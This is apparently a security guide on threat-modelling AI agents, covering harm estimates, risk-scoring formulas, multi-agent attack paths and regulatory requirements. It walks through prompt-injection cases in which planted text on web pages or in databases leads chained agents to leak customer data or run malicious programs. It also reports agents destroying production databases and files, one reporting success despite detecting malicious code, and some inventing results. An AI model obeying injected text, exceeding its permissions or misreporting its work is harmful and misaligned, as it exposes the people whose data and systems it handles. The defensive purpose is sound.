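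Having none of these triggers does not by itself qualify an agent for a light review, because it can still do a great deal of damage by misusing even a narrow, properly authorised permission.

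## Estimating how much harm the agent could complete

Once the team knows what the agent can reach, the team needs to estimate how much harm the agent could do before something stops it. An agent that can only issue refunds could still issue hundreds of wrong ones overnight.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI separates three concepts that are easy to confuse. The reachable surface is everything in the inventory. The effective blast radius, or blast radius for short, is the harm still possible after the organisation has enforced its security controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before it needs a separate decision from a person or from an enforced rule it can't change.

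Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared drive. Deleted files go to a bin, and an employee has to confirm before any are permanently deleted. The agent's reachable surface is every file on the drive. Its maximum completed effect is to put every file in the bin, which would stop work until someone restored them. The blast radius is wider because the employee might confirm a permanent deletion without looking.

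OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one alone. But it has already read the records, and it could still send the data out by another permitted route, such as a web request. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it can send.

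### Making the estimate

The estimate starts with the worst outcome. To identify it, *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), a guide from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, suggests considering data the agent could leak or corrupt, systems it could disable, bad decisions it could make at scale, and false information it could plant in shared records or other agents.

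It helps to decide how bad an outcome would be before considering how it could happen. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) do this for a hospital assistant by assigning impact to the attacker's final goal, such as leaking patient records, and separately scoring how hard each route to that goal would be. A leak then counts as equally serious whether it began with a stolen password or a hostile prompt.

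For each outcome, the team then needs four facts:

- how many people, records or dollars a single action affects
- how fast the agent can repeat the action
- how long it would take for someone to notice
- whether anyone could reverse the result, and how quickly.

People tend to underestimate how quickly an agent can do harm. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. A person watching the screen could not have reacted in time to save most of them. The team should base its estimate on the fastest rate that the surrounding systems allow, even if the agent normally works much more slowly.

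For the time until someone notices, it should assume a bad moment, such as a Friday evening.

### A refund agent

The following figures are illustrative. A refund agent may pay up to $200 at a time, the payment system lets it make 60 payments an hour, and staff notice errors after 8 hours. The money exposed is

amount per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone notices = $200 × 60 × 8 = $96,000.

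The company could require an employee's approval for any refund above $50, or cap total refunds at $2,000 a day. The last column shows what happens if an error starts at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later.

| Control | Exposed after 8 hours | Exposed after a weekend |
|---|---|---|
| None | $96,000 | $768,000 |
| Approval above $50 | $24,000 | $192,000 |
| Daily cap of $2,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

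Approval still leaves $24,000 of exposure because the agent can keep making $50 refunds without asking anyone. The exposure stays that low only if employees reject the bad requests above $50. With up to 60 requests an hour to review, they might start approving them without really checking, which Agentic Threat Modeling's glossary calls rubber-stamping. If they approved everything, the exposure would return to $96,000.

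The cap works much better because it limits the total. At $200 a time, the agent would reach it after ten refunds, which would take ten minutes. The weekend figure is $8,000 because the period touches four calendar days and the cap resets at midnight. But genuine customers have to wait once the agent reaches the cap, and an attacker could use it up on purpose. The company could let staff issue further refunds by hand.

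Faster detection would help too. If an alert led someone to stop the agent within half an hour, the exposure would be $6,000 even without a cap. A circuit breaker halts the agent automatically when the agent passes a limit on cost, errors or number of actions, so it doesn't depend on anyone answering the alert.

Each of these limits must be enforced outside the model. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means in the payment system. If the $2,000 cap were only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the estimate would still be $96,000.

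### Harm that a cap can't restore

Suppose the same agent can read 20,000 customer records, and a hostile email gets it to send some of them to a stranger. A limit of 50 records a day would slow the leak, but an attacker could still collect 1,500 in 30 days. The company can absorb a wrong refund or ask for the money back, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's home address.

Some leaked data loses its value if the company acts quickly. The company can cancel a leaked key, and a bank can replace a card number, but nobody can replace a patient's medical history. The team should count every record the agent could disclose before someone noticed, and treat the loss as permanent unless the data can be replaced. Giving the agent access to only one customer's record at a time limits the harm more than a daily limit does, because the agent cannot reach the other records.

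Deleted data can be recovered only if a usable copy exists. PocketOS eventually recovered its database, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. Recovery didn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday, so the estimate should include the harm done while data is being restored. A backup should count as protection only if the agent's credentials can't delete it and someone has practised restoring from it.

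### Mistakes made with valid commands

No attacker was involved at PocketOS, and the hosting company's systems carried out a valid request. Other cases look similar. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

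*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security firm Cyera, reports 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, and its count can't show how common such failures are. But 188 cases are too many to dismiss as freak accidents.

Defences against hostile text don't prevent this kind of accident. A prompt injection filter would not flag a developer's request to tidy up a test database, and the database would accept the agent's command because the credential was genuine. The harm to estimate is what a single valid command could destroy if the agent ran it on the wrong target. This estimate uses the same four facts as for an attack, although an accident usually starts with one bad command, while an attacker may choose the worst moment and keep going.

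### Scoring methods

Dollar estimates take some work, and several organisations offer scores instead. The Cloud Security Alliance's formula is

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact.

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system, and autonomy is how far it can act without human approval. Permission covers what it can read, change or run. Impact is the maximum plausible harm in one adverse scenario. The Cloud Security Alliance mentions a five-point scale, but the one it prints runs from 1 to 3. A tool that suggests marketing content scores 1 on all four factors, which multiply to a total of 1. An agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for each of the others. The alliance gives the total as 48, but those scores multiply to 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48. The same 48 appears in the alliance's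 *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025).

OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, is more elaborate. Version 0.8 starts from a score in CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, and raises it according to how the agent works:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, tools, natural-language control, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, contact with other agents and self-modification. T ranges from 0.5 to 1, depending on whether attackers already exploit the flaw. M is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

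In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but F is 6.5 and T is 0.97, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With M at 1, adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 7.1, which OWASP classes as high.

### Whether multiplying the scores makes sense

Most of these inputs are ordinal. The order of values on an ordinal scale is known, but the distance between them is not (Arvidsson, 2018, *On the use of ordinal scoring scales in social life cycle assessment*). A 3 for autonomy means more autonomy than a 2, but not necessarily 50% more. The refund calculation doesn't have this problem, because twice as many refunds cost twice as much.

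When scores are multiplied, the ranking of two agents can depend on which numbers stand for low, medium and high. Suppose one agent scores 3, 3, 1 and 1 on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, and another scores 2, 2, 2 and 1. The first looks riskier, with a product of 9 against 8. If the alliance had labelled low, medium and high as 1, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the same agents would score 16 and 27, and the second would look riskier.

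The formula also counts permission and autonomy twice. The alliance defines impact as the harm possible "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", then multiplies it by separate scores for permission and autonomy. Cutting autonomy from 2 to 1 therefore halves the total whether or not it halves the harm, though the alliance presents multiplication as an advantage because small improvements lower the total a lot. The alliance sensibly advises keeping the four separate scores, since systems with equal totals can have very different risks.

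Its written examples are more useful than its arithmetic, but they depend on details that a short description leaves out. It rates a shop's chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules as medium risk because the company can correct mistakes. That is reasonable with a $2,000 cap, but a small shop might not survive losing $768,000 over a weekend.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across findings and to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. However, its own formula averages ten ordinal scores when it divides F by 10. The bands also do little to separate findings, because all ten of OWASP's worked examples come out as high or critical. Extorting one chief executive with a faked identity scores 9.3, and shutting off a city's water scores 9.2, so a team that followed OWASP's advice would give them equal priority.

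AIVSS also handles limits badly. The refund cap reduces the money exposed over 8 hours by 98%, but the mitigation factor can reduce a score by at most a third. OWASP calls that maximum reduction provisional and says no mitigation can fully remove the risk that agents add. A cap might also lower other inputs, such as the score for tools, but the result wouldn't show how much money could still be lost.

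Accidents are even harder to score with AIVSS, because it requires a CVSS score for a flaw. For example, OWASP's own list of risks includes an agent that misreads "clear cache" and deletes the root directory, using commands it was allowed to run. An assessor would have to decide what the flaw was before scoring it.

Simpler grids that multiply likelihood by impact have been criticized for longer. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical grids may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A grid can do worse than guessing when rare events tend to be the severe ones, which seems likely for agents.

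*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) uses such a grid, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 each. It uses their product only to look up a category: 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. That is more careful than treating the product as a measurement, but an unlikely catastrophe still scores 1 × 3, so it can't be rated above medium. Suppose a medium-impact error costs $1,000 and happens daily, while a high-impact error costs $10 million and happens once in ten years. The grid rates the daily error high and the rare one medium, although the daily error costs $365,000 a year and the rare one averages $1 million a year.

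An organisation with 200 agents can still use scores to decide which to look at first, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether an agent gets a full review. OWASP is working on a decision-tree method to use alongside AIVSS, and that method may be better for that second decision.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

Before the team estimates the harm, the person who would answer for the loss should write down the most harm the organisation will accept from one incident, so that the team can compare its estimate with that limit. If the team set the limit afterwards, it would be tempted to choose one that the agent already met. The limit might be $5,000, ten customers' records and two hours without service. Under the $5,000 limit, the refund agent fails with no controls, and also when only refunds above $50 need approval. With the daily cap, it passes if someone checks every day, but fails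 if errors can continue all weekend.

An organisation's size matters here, but in the opposite direction from the headcount rule. A large retailer could lose $96,000 without much trouble, while the same loss might make a company of five miss payroll. The smaller company should therefore tolerate less financial loss, and more of its agents will exceed that limit. Tolerance for harm to other people shouldn't rise with the company's wealth, because leaking a customer's medical history harms the customer just as much when the company is rich.

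### Outcomes that are triggers at any probability

Expected loss, the harm multiplied by its probability, is useful for deciding how much a review is worth. But nobody has a reliable probability for most agent failures, and a small error in a tiny probability can greatly change the result. Some harms are serious enough that an agent able to complete them should get a full review, even if they are unlikely.

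| Outcome the agent can complete | What would remove the trigger |
|---|---|
| Injury or death | A safety control on the equipment that the agent can't override |
| Disclosure of many people's private data | Access to only one person's record at a time |
| Permanent loss of data that the organisation or its customers depend on | A tested backup that the agent's credentials can't reach |
| Financial loss above the tolerance | An enforced cap below the tolerance |

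An agent counts as able to complete a harm only if the team can trace a route through permissions in the inventory to the outcome, with no independent decision on the way. Almost any agent might contribute to a death through some unlikely chain of events, so without this requirement the rule would send everything to a full review. For example, a canteen-menu agent has such a route if it sends orders straight to an automated kitchen that serves people with nut allergies, but not if a cook checks its suggestions for allergens.

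## When several agents work together

A route from a permission to serious harm can run through more than one agent. Suppose the subscription company sets up three agents to stop customers leaving. The first reads a fixed list of rivals' public web pages and summarises their price changes. The second uses the summary to search the customer records for people who might switch. The third emails those people an offer.

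| Agent | What it can do | Rule of Two properties, taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Read the listed public pages | A: untrusted input |
| Records agent | Search all customer records | B: sensitive data |
| Mailer | Send any text to any address | C: external communication |

The rule allows two properties and each agent has one, so a reviewer who checked the agents separately would approve all three. Now suppose someone edits a rival's page to include a request to send customers' names and addresses to an outside mailbox. The web reader copies the request into its summary. The records agent treats the summary as part of its task and adds the names and addresses to its results. The mailer receives the data and the destination and sends the email, without any agent having exceeded its permissions.

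### Tracing the path and cutting it

OpenAI advises security teams to trace the path from low-trust input to a consequential effect, then find the independent boundary that limits the effect. With several agents, the team can do this by labelling the messages on its data flow diagram. A message gets label A if any of it comes from an outsider's text, and B if it contains private data. An agent takes on the labels of every message it receives. The records agent then has A and B, and the mailer fails the rule because it has all three properties. This was missed when the agents were checked separately because messages from the company's own agents were treated as trusted.

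A quicker check is to treat the whole group as one agent with every agent's permissions. If the combined agent has no more than two of the three properties, the group passes. If it has all three, the team needs to trace the messages between agents, because they may not exchange anything that matters.

The company could cut the path in three places.

| Where | Change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
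| Web reader to records agent | Pass only a product from a fixed list and a price | The price could be false |
| Records agent to mailer | Pass customer numbers, and let the mail system look up the addresses | The list could contain the wrong customers |
| Mailer to the outside world | Send only approved templates to addresses on file | Customers could get an offer the company didn't intend |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one agent reads the untrusted text and another acts. The first can pass the second only numbers, true/false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain a new instruction. In the paper's shopping example, the reading agent turns each product review into two whole numbers, one of which rates how strongly the review supports the product, from 0 to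 10. The design stopped prompt injection in all three of the paper's case studies. However, a fake review can still raise the score, and someone has to decide in advance which values each task needs.

The company should probably make the first and last cuts. The first keeps the planted request away from the customer records, and the last limits the harm if the records agent makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

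### How trouble passes between agents

The planted request gains authority as it moves from the web page to the records agent, which receives it as part of an assignment rather than as a stranger's text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem in a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. Each agent was protected with CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the agent's actions without seeing any outside text, while a second model with no tools processes that text.

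The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted request to email a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the planted request inside it, in its instructions to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". To prevent it, they propose that information should never become more trusted just because it passes from one agent to another.

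Warnings can also get lost between agents, and a warning protects the system only if something acts on it. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes trials in which a coding agent recognised a program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the coordinator. The coordinator then told the agent to run the program.

One agent can also hand its token to another, which causes the same problem as a shared key. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the logs look normal. OpenAI recommends exchanging a token that represents the task for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific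 resource and action. It also advises checking that delegated work stops when someone suspends an agent, since a helper may still hold a valid credential.

Agents that share memory can affect each other without exchanging messages. One saves a note, and another may act on it weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, cites an attack that used ordinary queries to plant false memories. The attacker got an entry into memory 98.2% of the time, though harm requires a later step. On the diagram, the team should draw shared memory as a handoff from every agent that can write to it to every agent that reads it.

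Ordinary errors spread by the same routes. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, some helpers that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The coordinator sometimes carried on as if it had the data it asked for. Software could catch this by requiring the helper to return the machine and dates in separate fields and rejecting any that don't match the request.

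In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, planning, retrieval and execution agents keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then start inventing results, which others accept as true. Tasks can multiply quickly. If an agent replaces each failed task with two more, and those fail too, the tenth round of replacements contains 1,024 tasks. An enforced limit on tasks and spending prevents this.

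After any of these failures, someone has to work out what happened. If the three-agent campaign leaked customer data, the mail server's log would contain an email from the mailer and the database's log would contain a valid search, but the web page would appear in neither. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a unified log of all exchanges between agents. For the campaign, a shared task number on every summary, search and email would let staff trace the leak back to the page. The log should also record who started the task, because an agent's name alone doesn't show whose authority it acted on.

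### How often attacks spread

Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They asked each system to open a web page with a fake error message designed to make it download and run a malicious program. The attack succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of trials, depending on how the framework coordinated its agents. Standard prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems.

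The GPT-4o results show that a model's refusals may reveal little about a system built from it. No GPT-4o system ran a malicious program when users directly asked it to, but with the fake error message, the systems ran one in 58% to 90% of trials. The experiment had no single-agent version, so it can't show how much of the increase came from having several agents and how much from a cleverer attack. The models are also old now.

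Peters-Gill and colleagues included newer models. They split the tools for office, banking, messaging and travel tasks among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with protected handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
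| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly every attack, which suggests that separate checks have some use. The few attacks that got through, about nine in 4,745, all did so at a handoff between agents. The test used a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knew about this gap could target it. The researchers also prove that separate protection can't guarantee safety in a hierarchy of agents that read untrusted data and can freely pass it into one another's instructions.

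The protected handoff sends instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. Adding it reduces task success only slightly once the agents themselves are protected. For the two strongest models, using CaMeL in each agent reduced success on the maintenance tasks by 13.4 percentage points, and protecting the handoffs reduced it by another 0.85 points.

Documents and other tool outputs may be an easier route for attackers than messages between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested both on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Attacks through documents and other tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for attacks through messages between agents. The paper used three older models and reported the highest rate for each attack. Signing the messages cut the success rate of message attacks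 to 2.8% but left the rate for document and tool-output attacks at 43%, because a signature shows which agent sent a message, not whether a hostile document influenced it. Signing combined with three other defences, including limits on each agent's tools, cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

Some attacks don't spread between agents. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) includes a group chat in which one agent revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it. In a separate test in the same paper, with a coordinator and helpers, a hostile prompt failed in all five trials but worked in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate.

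The evidence is thin overall. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials, and found that most of the testing was on single agents.

### Whether the number of agents matters

The overview of the *MAESTRO* playbook claims that the attack surface of a multi-agent system grows combinatorially with the number of components. There is some logic to this, since *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five agents form 10. But if one of the five is a coordinator and every message goes through it, there are only four channels.

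*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding agents. Its basic system had a coordinator, a database agent and an agent that sent email. Only privileged users could read a private table of Social Security numbers. The attacker lacked this access but could plant text in a public table and wait for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question that retrieved it. The database agent then became a confused deputy, with that user's authority to read the private table.

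The researchers repeated the test with one, two, three and five agents. These are the average number of user questions per successful attack on their medium-sized database, so a higher number is safer.

| Model | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No successes | No successes |
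| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | 450 | No successes | No successes |

The two GPT-4.1 models became easier to attack as agents were added, o4-mini became harder, and Gemini showed no clear trend. Figures of 250 or more are based on only one or two successes. The comparison is also imperfect because the smaller systems had no email agent, so the attacker tried to copy the private data into the public table instead. Still, a rule based on the number of agents would have predicted these results badly.

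Which model read the planted text mattered more. With Claude Sonnet 4 as coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other agents, an attack succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions. With the models swapped, it succeeded at most once every 84 questions, and in most settings never. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini reworded the planted instruction, so the coordinator did not detect anything suspicious. A strong coordinator therefore gives little protection if a weaker model reads the text from outsiders.

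A system with two agents can need far more analysis than one with twenty. For example, twenty identical helpers might run under one account, each summarising a different public report for an employee. They can't change or send anything else, and they all have the same access. A hostile report could produce a bad summary, but the attacker would gain nothing by taking over a second helper. By contrast, when a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, neither firm can inspect the other's instructions, permissions or logs, and each agent reads text that the other firm controls. A manipulated message could commit the retailer to an order.

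Adding agents to check actions can also create a false sense of security. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. But if the approving agents use the same model and read the same hostile text, they could all make the same mistake, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent approval.

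### Separating agents as a defence

Splitting one agent into several can make a system safer. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) started with a single email assistant and collected 649 attacks that had worked on it. They divided the job between a reader, which saw the emails but couldn't send any, and an actor, which could send emails but saw only the reader's summary.

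| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 |
| Single agent with a structured summary | 92 |
| Reader and actor | 2 |
| Reader and actor with a structured summary | 0 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the defence's effect. The single agent scores 649 because the researchers selected attacks that had beaten it, and some of those would probably have failed on a second try. Also, nobody designed the attacks to get past a reader and an actor. Material from the attacks still reached 63.7% of the summaries in the last design, so an attacker who tailored the wording might do better. Even so, selection alone can't easily explain a fall from 649 to 2.

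*Twin Agent* (2026) uses a similar split, in which one agent explores untrusted material and may send only compact hints to the agent that acts. This substantially reduced successful attacks but provides no formal guarantee. Changing how much the hints can contain trades security against usefulness.

The three-agent campaign uses separate agents for reading and sending, but it is still unsafe because the agents pass each other free text and the mailer can write to anyone. Separation helps when the agent that reads outsiders' text has no dangerous tools and software restricts what it can pass on. Giving the agents different names or instructions helps very little if they share one powerful credential.

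### When coordination calls for a full review

Coordination is a trigger in three situations:

- An outsider's text can pass through one agent and influence another that has more access, and the result could exceed the organisation's tolerance for harm.
- One agent can lend another its authority, and no enforced limit controls what the second agent may do with it or for how long.
- An agent run by another organisation can influence what the organisation's own agents change, send or agree to.

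Restricted handoffs or narrow, expiring credentials can remove the first two triggers once someone has tested these controls. The third is harder to remove, but a company could limit a supplier's agent to submitting a price and a quantity through a form. Runaway loops don't need a separate trigger, because an enforced spending limit keeps their cost within the tolerance. The team should add any missing logs before launch, whether its review is full or light.

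According to *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, a review of an agent that works alone can leave out forged or altered messages between agents, collusion, conflicting state across agents and the takeover of a coordinator. It still covers prompt injection, excessive permissions, confused deputies, outside services and people who approve requests without checking them. The list of possible attackers is shorter and takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, compared with one to two hours for a multi-agent system.

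A single agent that handles several requests at once is an exception. If the support assistant could issue refunds, two copies of it might read the same account before either recorded a payment, and both might refund the same charge. The refund system itself should reject the second payment.

The team also needs to confirm that the agent works alone. Some agents create helper agents while they run, and a tool bought from another company may use an agent internally. If the supplier can't say whether it does, the team should keep the multi-agent threats in the review.

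## Laws, standards and contracts that require an analysis

A law or a customer can require a written analysis even if an agent works alone, has narrow permissions and can do little harm. The team should check for such requirements early, because they apply whatever the inventory shows and some have deadlines.

As of December 2026, very few rules call for a threat model by name. The main texts that do are non-binding guidance and voluntary standards. The binding laws require a risk assessment but don't specify the method. A threat model can supply much of that assessment, but the law may also require the organisation to address other matters, such as whether it needs to collect the data at all.

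### Rules that name threat modelling

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring a threat model. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers do threat modelling throughout the design process and include the results when they apply to sell a device. The threat model should cover the whole system the device works in and state its assumptions. For instance, manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter or replay its traffic.

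Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding requirements for any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Anyone applying to sell such a device must submit a list of its software components and information showing that it meets the section's security requirements. Manufacturers may leave out a threat model if their approach still satisfies the law, but they will need other convincing evidence.

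The FDA expects the documentation to grow with the cybersecurity risk, and small manufacturers get no exemption. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs little documentation, but the same thermometer needs much more if it joins a network or its readings feed a safety-critical control system.

The FDA also says that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. That supports requiring a full threat model when certain outcomes are possible, however unlikely they are. This reasoning is less helpful for accidents like the one at PocketOS, where nobody exploited a weakness.

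The European standards body ETSI requires threat modelling in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard covers businesses of any type that build or run AI systems and individuals who build them, but not academics whose systems are only for research. Organisations must analyse threats, and must repeat the threat modelling when a new or changed setting creates security risks. They must also limit the system's permissions to what it needs and assess the risk of those permissions.

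An organisation has to meet these requirements only if it adopts the standard or if a contract, regulator or law imposes it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text as a national standard, but doing so does not make it law.

The standard's examples of threats to consider don't suit agents very well. They include data poisoning (planting bad training data), model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether someone's record was in the training data). A company that rents its model from a supplier can do little about any of these. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the standard's introduction but not in the provision on threat modelling. For most agents, the requirement to assess permissions is more useful.

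### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires risk management for "high-risk" AI systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk purposes, including scoring people's creditworthiness. Answering support email is not on the list, even for an assistant that can open every customer's account. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products can also be high-risk.

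The provider must do most of the work. This is usually the organisation that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse, test the system before release and judge the remaining risk acceptable. A team could use threat modelling to find many of these risks, though the article does not mention it.

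artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* adds a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. It tells the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but does not name cybersecurity there, so providers may have to argue for their own idea of what is appropriate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

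The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates get some relief, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* warns that a significant design change afterwards brings in the full duties. Letting an agent make decisions that it previously only suggested might count as such a change.

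Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that providers must finish the technical documentation before they release the system. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce, but they still have to manage the risks.

### Other rules that require a risk assessment

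Four more sets of rules could apply to an agent. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software products, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health records. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, which card companies and banks enforce through contracts.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must produce | When | Small firms |
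|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU | A cybersecurity risk assessment in the technical file | Before sale, from 11 December 2027, with later updates | Simplified file for micro and small firms |
| DORA | Most EU banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial firms | A documented framework for managing technology risk, and an assessment of each major change | Since 17 January 2025 | A few exemptions, and simpler duties for some others |
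| HIPAA Security Rule | US health insurers, most healthcare providers, and contractors that handle their electronic patient data | An "accurate and thorough" risk analysis | Already in force, with updates as things change | No exemption, but security measures may reflect size |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that store, process or transmit card data | A data flow diagram, and risk analyses for certain controls | Already in force, with a yearly check of which systems it covers | Shorter self-assessment for many small merchants |

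The CRA covers an app that customers install, along with the remote processing the app depends on, but generally not a service that runs only on the supplier's servers. A product may fall under both the CRA and the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements should count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. The CRA's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities started in September 2026, before the rest of its requirements.

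Under DORA, a bank that lets an agent approve payments may well be making a major change, which would require a new assessment. The HIPAA analysis must cover all the electronic patient data an organisation holds, so an agent that reads patient records belongs in it from the start. In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter rule that would require a written technology inventory and a network map, so affected organisations should check which version is in force.

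A company can reduce the work PCI DSS requires by designing the refund agent to see only a payment reference and never a card number. Fewer of the requirements are then likely to apply to the agent, but the company still has to check whether the agent could reach the systems that hold the card numbers.

### Voluntary guidance

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, so its "shall" statements are requirements only for organisations that choose to follow it. ETSI based its standard on the code, and the two have nearly identical provisions on threat modelling and permissions.

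The government also commissioned a guide to applying the code, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos expects a small organisation that builds its own language model to do the same type of threat modelling as a large supplier. The small organisation can adapt the work to its resources when it checks permissions and connections to other tools.

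The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on agents is voluntary too. But customers can write any of these documents into a contract, and after an incident a court or regulator may compare a company's actions with the guidance.

### How the law treats small firms

Some small firms are fully exempt. The EU's NIS2 directive, which requires security risk management in sectors such as energy and health, generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees. DORA exempts insurance brokers below a certain size, but its exemptions also depend on the type of business. An insurance broker with 200 employees can be exempt, while a payment firm with five must still comply, though with simpler duties.

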